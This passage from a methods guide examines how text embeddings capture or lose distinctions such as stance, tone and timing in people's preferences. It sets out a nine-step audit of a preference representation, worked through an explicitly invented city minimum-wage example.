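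*Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the same Qwen encoder. In one of its tests, each question is about one of two aspects of a text. A score of 100 means that the encoder ignores the question, and 200 means that it always follows it. Qwen scored 190 with an instruction. But on a sentence-similarity test where the instruction does not pick between two aspects, its correlation with the right answers was slightly below zero. The paper speculates that instruction training teaches an encoder to shift all the embeddings for a task together instead of picking out the words that a question is about.

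Neither 2026 paper tests stance. Trying an instruction takes almost no effort, but a city should check it on its own residents' votes before relying on it.

### Models that process both texts together

An encoder computes a comment's vector from that comment alone, without using the text that the software will compare it with. Some models take both texts as one input, so they can compare them word by word. Truong and colleagues' retrained encoder scored 40.6% on the test of contrasting search queries. Llama-3-8B, a much larger language model, scored 74.0% on the same test without special training when given each query and both documents.

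A model that processes a query and a document together can still fail to separate opposing stances. Sparacino and colleagues used one such model, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, to reorder the untuned encoder's results, and the wrong-side share fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. When they used it to reorder the fine-tuned encoder's results, the share rose from 2% to 35.3%. The reranker could have compared the stances, but its training had evidently rewarded topical relevance.

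Joint processing can predict real preferences well, as GPT-4o did in the abortion survey from *Generative Social Choice*, but it takes more computation. With 500 participants and 500 comments, an encoder processes 1,000 texts, while a joint model processes 250,000 participant-comment pairs. Joint processing also produces no vectors, so the city would need another way to group residents by opinion.

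### Tone may be the preference

All of these repairs treat some differences between texts as irrelevant, and Blair and colleagues explicitly discount style and wording. This seems right for a ballot on the minimum wage, because an angry supporter and a polite one want the same policy. But a person choosing between two chatbot answers may agree with both and care only about the tone. One of PReF's reward directions, for example, separated informal answers from formal ones.

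Suppose two answers give the same advice, but the gentle one is 2 units higher than the blunt one on a tone coordinate. For a user who gives tone a weight of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an 88% chance of choosing the gentle answer. If retraining shrinks the tone coordinate to a quarter of its size, the prediction drops to 62%. The software could restore the original prediction by raising the user's weight to 4, but the ridge formula implies it would need 16 times as many ratings to learn that weight equally well. If retraining removes tone completely, the prediction is 50% whatever weight the user gives tone.

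Developers cannot easily remove tone from an embedding while keeping stance, because the two are hard to separate in ordinary text. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, found that knowing whether a tweet's language is positive or negative helps to predict its stance but is not sufficient. In the collection used in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), 80% of supportive texts had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of opposing texts had more negative than positive words. The stance models in that study still relied on these words, and adding negative words to a supportive text often misled them. Discarding tone may therefore remove some evidence of stance, but an encoder that keeps it will misread people who argue against a proposal in cheerful language.

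Tone can also matter in a deliberation. On Polis and Remesh, people vote on comments, not directly on policies. A resident may vote against a comment because it is insulting, even though she agrees with its conclusion, and a city looking for common ground would want to know that.

Blair and colleagues' instructions tell GPT-4o to change the "framing" of a match as well as its vocabulary. This treats more than tone as nuisance, since two people who support a raise for different reasons can count as a match. That is harmless for a referendum, but when a panel is choosing which questions to answer, the reasons may be what matters most. Blair and colleagues also filter out issues that are matters of "personal lifestyle preferences". This is sensible for political deliberation, which is all they set out to model, but it leaves the training with almost nothing from the areas where style is most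 likely to be the preference.

It is unknown whether the tuned encoder represents tone less well, because this was not measured. The chatbot survey cannot settle the question because it collected people's views about personalisation, and its results are mixed in any case.

### Does the choice of prompt matter?

One defence of the method is that it does not depend on one prompt or one model's idea of an opposite stance. Blair and colleagues tested this by rewriting the same 2,000 opinions with two other prompts, and with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of GPT-4o. One new prompt asked for statements the person would agree with or reject. The other left out the example and did not mention political issues. Accuracy stayed between 79.2% and 80.6% on hard triplets and between 67.6% and 68.5% on natural data.

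This is good evidence that the wording of the prompt matters little. But all the prompts ask for the same kind of hard triplet, and the test triplets follow the same rule. The experiment varies how GPT-4o or another model carries out the choice of what counts as nuisance, but not the choice itself. When Blair and colleagues varied which of the two rewrites kept the original wording, accuracy on natural data ranged from 64.3% to 68.5%, over four times the range they got by changing the prompt or the model.

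To test this choice, researchers could write a second set of triplets in which the match keeps the anchor's tone, while the distractor keeps the anchor's stance but changes the tone. They could then train one encoder on each set and compare how well the two predict votes on policies and choices between chatbot answers. If tone is irrelevant to preferences in one setting but determines them in the other, each encoder should do better in its own setting. A developer who needs both would then be better off with one frozen encoder and a separate set of weights for each setting.

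## How to audit a preference representation

Developers can test for missing or weak distinctions before anyone relies on the predictions. Each of the nine steps below includes a result that counts as failure. Most failures indicate one of the four problems from the first section: a distinction is lost, outweighed or hard to learn, or the representation is skewed.

Suppose that 600 residents of a city have each written a comment on the minimum wage and voted on 40 comments by others. The city's software ranks comments for each resident by cosine similarity to the resident's own comment, and uses these rankings to pick five comments for the council. When a resident agreed with one comment and disagreed with another, the software ranks the right one higher 66% of the time. (All figures for this city are invented.)

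The city sets a pass mark of 80% before it runs anything, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results. If a share p of n tests succeeds, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tests this is at most ±10 percentage points, and with 400 it is at most ±5.

### Step 1: list the distinctions that matter

The city interviews people a new minimum wage would affect, including some who never comment online. It also collects written reasons for votes, and uses inventories such as Schwartz's 19 values to ask people about concerns they might not raise themselves.

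Questions about specific comments are probably more useful than questions about general priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared ways of predicting which chatbot answers people reward. People's concrete feedback on other conversations predicted this better than their slider ratings of what was important to them, at least when the researchers matched both to features of the answers. Adding the slider ratings to the feedback made the predictions worse.

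The city ends up with 11 distinctions. To check the list, it asks 200 other residents to explain a vote in their own words and then match the explanation to the list. If more than 10% choose "none of these", the list fails. In the first round, 34 people (17%) choose it, many because they care about whether tips count towards the wage. The city adds this distinction and repeats the check with 200 new residents, and the figure falls to 6%.

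*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) includes an example of this check. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, and they chose "other reason(s)" instead of a listed reason 8.35% of the time. The paper concludes that its 21 categories cover more than 90% of all real human preferences. That claim is too strong, because the figure is a share of choices made by 50 people. The remaining 8% could include a concern that decides every choice for one person in twenty.

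Four of the city's 12 distinctions are enough to follow the rest of the audit:

- **Stance:** raise the wage or leave it.
- **Coverage:** every employer or only large ones.
- **Timetable:** at once or over five years.
- **Late condition:** a condition in the last paragraph of a long submission, such as "only if the city cuts business taxes".

### Step 2: write reversals and paraphrases

For each distinction, the city needs 100 triplets. Each has an original comment, a reversal that changes only this distinction, and a paraphrase that changes only the wording. For the timetable:

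- Original: "Raise the minimum wage to $15 at once."
- Reversal: "Raise the minimum wage to $15 over five years."
- Paraphrase: "Make the minimum wage $15 immediately."

A language model can draft the triplets, but people should check them. Three residents read each triplet without knowing which rewrite is which. They say which rewrite the original writer would endorse and whether anything else has changed. The city keeps a triplet only if all three agree. If it discards more than a third of the triplets for a distinction, it has probably defined that distinction badly and should return to step 1.

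The city should also measure word overlap, because the same instructions can produce very different tests. Using one prompt, Blair and colleagues got reversals from GPT-4o that shared 70% of their distinct words with the original, and reversals from the smaller GPT-4o-mini that shared 55%. When they asked GPT-4o for paraphrases in nearly the same wording instead of new words, the overlap rose to 91%. An auditor can therefore choose the overlap, and this city gives its paraphrases about the same overlap as its reversals so that overlap alone can't explain a failure.

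### Step 3: compare the distances

For vectors of length 1, the distance between two texts is √(2 − 2 × cosine). In Blair and colleagues' example about religion and politics, the reversal had a cosine of 0.87 with the original and the paraphrase had 0.82:

- distance to the reversal: √(2 − 1.74) = 0.51
- distance to the paraphrase: √(2 − 1.64) = 0.60
- ratio: 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85

A triplet fails if the ratio is below 1, because the encoder then places a statement closer to the opposite view than to a paraphrase. After Blair and colleagues retrained the encoder, the cosine was 0.79 for the opposite view and 0.81 for the paraphrase. The ratio rose to 1.05, so this triplet now barely passes.

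The city counts how many of its triplets pass:

| Distinction | Passes out of 100 | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 86 | 79 to 93 | Unclear |
| Stance | 46 | 36 to 56 | Fails |
| Timetable | 22 | 14 to 30 | Fails |
| Late condition | 0 | n/a | Vectors are identical |

The interval for coverage includes the pass mark, so the city writes 300 more triplets. Of the 400 triplets now tested, 344 pass (86%, with an interval of 83% to 89%), so coverage passes.

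The late condition is lost, because it comes after the encoder's length limit. The city can fix this by embedding long submissions in parts.

Stance and the timetable could each be outweighed or hard to learn, and the city can't tell which from the distances. Testing 12 distinctions also risks false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve 95% intervals misses the true value is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The city therefore repeats each failed test on new triplets before acting on it.

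### Step 4: fit a probe and plot its learning curve

The city has a language model write 1,200 more comments for stance and 1,200 more for the timetable, and people check a random 200. For each set, the city trains a linear probe on up to 800 of the comments and tests it on the other 400.

The probe needs controls, as an earlier section explained for Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The city uses three:

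- **Separate originals.** Rewrites of one comment all go into training or all go into testing. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole prompts in their simulated data for the same reason, since a model can otherwise memorise which answer wins.
- **Scrambled labels.** A probe trained on these should score about 50% on new comments. When Eldagla and colleagues flipped preference labels and refitted their model, accuracy dropped to chance.
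- **Words alone.** A probe could learn that "not" means opposition. Tang and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how much a probe on each layer of the encoder gains over a probe on the word embeddings that enter it. The city also balances its comments so that "not" appears equally often on both sides ("do not leave the wage at $10").

The accuracy on new comments depends on how many labelled comments the probe has had:

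| Labelled comments | 25 | 100 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance (%) | 84 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| Timetable (%) | 51 | 57 | 74 | 85 |

Other features outweigh stance in cosine similarity, but a linear scorer can learn stance from the vectors with 25 examples. The city therefore replaces cosine similarity with a linear scorer fitted to the votes, with personal weights. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 79%.

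The timetable is hard to learn because only 36 of the residents' 600 comments mention one, while the probe passes with 800 labelled comments. Residents have cast about 1,440 votes on those 36 comments. More votes would give a better estimate of how popular each comment is, but they wouldn't add examples of how people describe a timetable.

If no probe passes and the vectors are not identical, the result is inconclusive. The city can try a more flexible probe with more data.

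### Step 5: plant a preference

Suppose the new scorer finds no sign that residents differ over the timetable. Either they don't differ, or the software couldn't have detected it. To find out, the city keeps the real comments and replaces the votes on timetable comments. It assigns half the residents to favour a fast raise and half to favour a slow one, and has each of them vote accordingly 90% of the time. It then fits the scorer as usual and tests it on held-out votes:

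| Planted preference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (coin tosses) | 50 |
| Stance | 87 |
| Timetable | 55 |
| Timetable, with an extra column that records it by hand | 78 |

No method could exceed 90% here. The third row is a failure, so the lack of a difference in the real votes means very little. The last row shows that the scorer and the number of votes are good enough when the timetable has its own column, so the weakness is in the vectors.

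The column gets only 78% because each resident has voted on just two or three timetable comments. Planting a weaker preference, such as 70% instead of 90%, would show how strong a real preference must be for the software to detect it.

Published results also show that a null result can depend on the method. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on the Community Alignment dataset. But Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used readable features instead of a reward model's directions, and report that personal weights on the subjective features improved predictions on the same dataset. The studies may differ in more than their features, so this doesn't settle who is right, but one method's failure to find a benefit is poor evidence that people agree.

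A method can also predict votes well without identifying what each person wants. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulation, their method matched roughly half of the users to another user's planted direction, so the city shouldn't use fitted weights to describe individual residents.

### Step 6: break the errors down by group and view

The new scorer's 79% is an average. The 60 small employers among the residents do much worse:

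| Residents | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small employers who care about the timetable | 35 | 50 |
| Other small employers | 25 | 76 |
| Everyone else | 540 | 81 |

The employers' combined accuracy is 61%, 20 points below everyone else's. If accuracy varies between employers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for their average is about ±4 points, so the representation is skewed against them. Splitting the employers by view suggests that this is because the scorer does no better than chance for those who care about the timetable, which step 4 showed was hard to learn.

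The interval should reflect the number of people, because one person's votes are not independent. Counting people instead of votes can change the conclusion. The effect of Blair and colleagues' retraining was statistically significant on 10 of 11 datasets when they counted comparisons, but on only 5 when they compared people.

The city should also decide in advance which errors to count. In Tang and colleagues' Reddit test, the political gap for keyword search was 0.195 among relevant articles, but only 0.001 when they counted all of the top ten articles. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one would mislead people. For groups of ten or twenty residents, the city can't estimate accuracy precisely enough to judge it, but it can read the individual errors.

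### Step 7: swap the encoder

The city repeats steps 3 to 6 with two other encoders, B and C, keeping the same votes, scorer and test sets. Stance fails the distance test with all three encoders. The timetable probe passes after only 100 labelled comments with encoder B, but does no better with encoder C than with the original. The city then has each version of the software pick five comments for the council. The slates from the original encoder and encoder B have three comments in common.

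The timetable problem therefore comes from particular encoders, and switching to encoder B would reduce it. A problem that persists across encoders is harder to trace, because it could come from the comments, the votes, the scorer or training practices that the encoders share. Including keyword search, as Tang and colleagues did, adds at least one method that shares none of that training.

Each encoder needs the input format its developers intended. Many use one prefix for queries and another, or none, for documents. Blair and colleagues found that ignoring these conventions consistently made such encoders look worse than they were. Stella, for example, scored 52.8% with its prompt for comparing sentences and 49.4% with its prompt for searching passages.

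Two encoders can be equally accurate and still represent residents differently. Blair and colleagues' projections of the original and retrained sentence-T5-XL predicted natural votes about equally well. Most of their 20 directions were similar, but on average the least similar pair had a cosine of only 0.17. This is why the city compares slates as well as scores.

### Step 8: compare with a full-text model and with people themselves

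An accuracy of 79% could be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent people are. The city asks 100 residents to repeat 20 of their votes two weeks later, and 82% of the answers are the same. Suppose everyone has a stable view but votes against it by mistake with probability e, independently each time. Two answers then match with probability

r = (1 − e)² + e²

If r is 0.82, then e is 0.10, so even a perfect model of residents' views would predict only 90% of their votes. In general, the ceiling on accuracy is (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2. If some people really changed their minds in those two weeks, the city has overestimated the mistakes and set the ceiling too low.

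The city also gives a language model the same training votes, along with the full text of each resident's comment and of the comments to be ranked:

| | Fitted scorer (%) | Full-text model (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79 | 86 | 90 |
| Small employers | 61 | 80 | 90 |

The 19-point gap for small employers means that the text contains evidence about their views that the software isn't using. If the full-text model had also scored 61%, the more likely explanation would be that the employers' comments reveal too little, and the city would have to ask them more questions. Blair and colleagues' error analysis found many short Polis comments with this problem.

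The full-text model is only a point of comparison, since it has leanings of its own, and it won't always be more accurate. In the *Generative Social Choice* survey on abortion, GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly. Blair and colleagues' linear map scored 88.3% and 85.5% on two abortion surveys from the same project. The methods had different information, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a fitted scorer on frozen vectors can evidently come close to a full-text model's accuracy.

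### Step 9: test the decision itself

The city also has to test the groups of residents and the five comments, because the council will see those rather than the triplets or probes.

Blair and colleagues tested grouping on three Remesh discussions:

1. They averaged the embeddings of each participant's comments to get one vector per person.
2. They sorted the people into 3, 5, 8 or 10 groups with k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together.
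3. For each person, they calculated the share of comments from their own group that the person agreed with, using only votes the person had cast, and the same share for comments from other groups.
4. They subtracted the second share from the first. They call the result the lift.
5. They shuffled the group labels and repeated the calculation. The lift was then never more than half a point from zero.

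Averaged over the four numbers of groups, the lift in percentage points was:

| Discussion | Original encoder | Retrained encoder | Projection fitted to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 8.4 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Right to assemble | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Retraining increased the mean lift by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.8. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats 12 combinations of discussion and group number as separate results when they reuse the same three sets of people. The projection increased the mean lift by 1.0 points, with an interval of −1.3 to 3.1. Its lift on foreign intervention was 11.4 points with five groups and 0.7 with eight, so an auditor who tried only one number of groups could have found a large lift or almost none. A small lift can also mean that there is little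 disagreement. On the right to assemble, for example, people agreed with about 78% of the comments from their own group.

To evaluate a selection of comments, Hafid and colleagues measure the share of people who approve of none of them, both overall and within political groups. They summarise the group shares by their median, which can hide the worst case. If five groups have 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 60% of their members left out, the median is 10%. An audit should therefore report the share for every group.

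Audits should also use only votes people actually cast. Testing embeddings against Remesh's predicted votes would be circular, because those predictions rely partly on embeddings. Hafid and colleagues used the predicted votes, but got the same findings on a second dataset with complete votes.

The city asks all 600 residents to vote on the five selected comments and on 20 others drawn at random. It then compares the software's slate with random slates of five from those 20:

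| Residents who approve of no comment on the slate | Software's slate (%) | Random slates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14 | 22 |
| Small employers | 45 | 30 |

The slate is better than chance for the city as a whole but worse than chance for small employers. This difference would be a reason not to use the slate even if every earlier test had passed. The city adds a question about the timetable to its form and records the answer in its own column. With the new slate, 12% of all residents and 20% of small employers approve of nothing on it. Blair and colleagues advise against basing any binding decisions on such embeddings.

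### Distinctions that nobody listed

Steps 2 to 5 test only the distinctions on the list. If no one has thought of a distinction, it has no triplets or probe, and the group that cares about it may be too small or too scattered to appear in step 6. Three techniques can suggest distinctions to add, but each can also miss some.

The easiest check is to read the largest errors. The city reads 100 comparisons that the scorer got badly wrong, with no more than five from any resident, and finds that 14 depend on whether younger workers should get the same wage. This question wasn't on the list, so the city returns to step 2. People should read the errors without fixed categories. In Blair and colleagues' error analysis, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" for only two of 913 errors. More than two errors probably had an unexpected cause, but a model given five explanations will usually pick one of them.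 Reading errors can't reveal a concern that no comment mentions, because nobody has voted on it.

#### Reconstructing text from vectors

An auditor can also try to turn a vector back into text and see what is missing. Vec2text, a method from 2023, reconstructs the text with two networks. The first generates a draft from the vector. The second repeatedly embeds the draft, compares the result with the target vector and corrects the text.

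Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on three encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. These are the shares it recovered exactly, apart from capitals and spacing:

| Encoder | General instructions (%) | Health-related instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5 | 47.4 |
| mistral-embed | 18.5 | 31.6 |
| GTR-base | 11.1 | 14.8 |

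Most reconstructions resembled the original without matching it exactly, with average similarity scores above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose. Those scores are little help in an audit, because a reconstruction that turned "should not rise" into "should rise" could still score very well. Elaasar and Lopes also did not separately measure how often reconstructions preserved numbers, names or keywords.

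The city could run its own test by reconstructing both versions of each timetable pair from their vectors. It needs both because a network that always writes "at once" would be right half the time. If the reconstructions usually have the correct timetable for both versions, the vectors contain that information. Failure is weaker evidence that they don't. Vec2text stops correcting when the cosine with the target stops improving, and a guess with the wrong timetable may already have a cosine close to 1. Another method might also succeed where this one fails.

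Training takes considerable computation, over 60 hours on five graphics cards for OpenAI's encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes methods that need less. One of them, Zero2Text, needs no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and the method scores them by querying the encoder. These methods were designed as attacks, so the audit itself carries a risk. If the city shares its vectors with outside auditors, it may also be sharing residents' comments.

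#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Ideally each number, or feature, stands for one readable concept. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual training loss,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original vector, z is the long list and ĥ is the vector rebuilt from it. The second term pushes most of z to zero. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the method is best suited to finding concepts nobody has specified, which is what an audit lacks.

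Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders directly on encoders' vectors. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), for example, did this with a search encoder called SimLM. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of Movva and colleagues' work, applied sparse autoencoders to embeddings of chatbot answers and found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six datasets. Movva and colleagues found that these preferences vary with the setting. For instance, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but PRISM's raters did not.

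However, an autoencoder trained on squared error can miss hard-to-learn distinctions. If the timetable has a tenth of the standard deviation of stance, ignoring it adds only a hundredth as much error as ignoring stance. The features may also reflect vocabulary more than meaning. *Latent Terms* reports that sparse autoencoders extract word-like vocabularies from search encoders, which an ordinary keyword search can then use.

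In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass texts through a separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, instead of the encoder. They then use an autoencoder with about 61,500 labelled features to record which concepts appear. As a test, they hid 10 unusual texts, including conservative economic opinions written in an academic tone, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the planted combinations. A language model that looked for correlations in the same texts found these combinations only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

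This method describes the comments, not the city's encoder, so the city would also have to test the encoder. It could list the concepts that Llama's features detect in at least 20 comments, then train a probe for each on the encoder's vectors. Concepts that the probes can't find are candidates for the list in step 1. Many of these will be false alarms because there are so many features, and people would have to read the comments to sort them out.

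Jiang and colleagues suggest that about 4,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 features lack labels because its developer, Goodfire, removed many it considered harmful. That may be reasonable for a public tool, but it is another decision about which differences count, and Goodfire made it before the city had collected any comments.

### What to write down

Encoder developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and how to use it. Blair and colleagues relied on these for the correct input formats. A general document can't cover how one city uses the encoder, so the city should keep its own record of:

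- the exact encoder version, input format, length limit and any processing of the vectors
- the list of distinctions, who contributed to it and what share of people chose "none of these"
- the pass marks, with the date when the city set them
- every result, including the groups that were too small to judge
- a sample of the exact text that the software sent to the encoder

The last item is easy to skip, but it can expose errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. Besides the stray brackets that inflated LoRe's results, Eldagla and colleagues found 151 turns with no rejected answer, for which the code had embedded an empty pair of brackets. They also found that the code mistakenly used a column from an internal part of the network instead of the reward model's scoring weights. Printing ten of the inputs could have revealed the brackets.

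### From results to diagnoses

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal and original have identical vectors | Lost | Embed long texts in parts, change the encoder, or ask people directly |
| Distance test fails, but a probe passes with few labels | Outweighed | Fit a new scorer and keep the encoder |
| Distance test fails, and a probe passes only with more labelled texts than the system will have | Hard to learn | Collect more varied texts, change the encoder, or add a column |
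| Vectors differ, but no probe passes | Undecided | Use a more flexible probe and more data |
| Software can't recover a planted preference, but can with an extra column | Lost or hard to learn; no conclusion about whether people differ | Use steps 3 and 4 to tell which |
| Software can't recover a planted preference even with an extra column | Too few votes or the wrong scorer | Collect more votes per person or change the scorer |
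| One group has low accuracy, and a full-text model does much better for it | Skewed | Find the distinction this group cares about and repeat steps 3 and 4 |
| One group has low accuracy, and a full-text model does no better | The group's texts probably reveal too little | Ask the group more questions |
| A verdict changes with the encoder | A property of the encoder | Choose the encoder by the distinctions that matter most |
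| Accuracy is close to the ceiling from repeated votes | Little left to gain on average | Check each group separately |
| Every test passes, but the final slate leaves a group out | An unlisted distinction or an unsuitable selection rule | Read the group's largest errors and return to step 1 |
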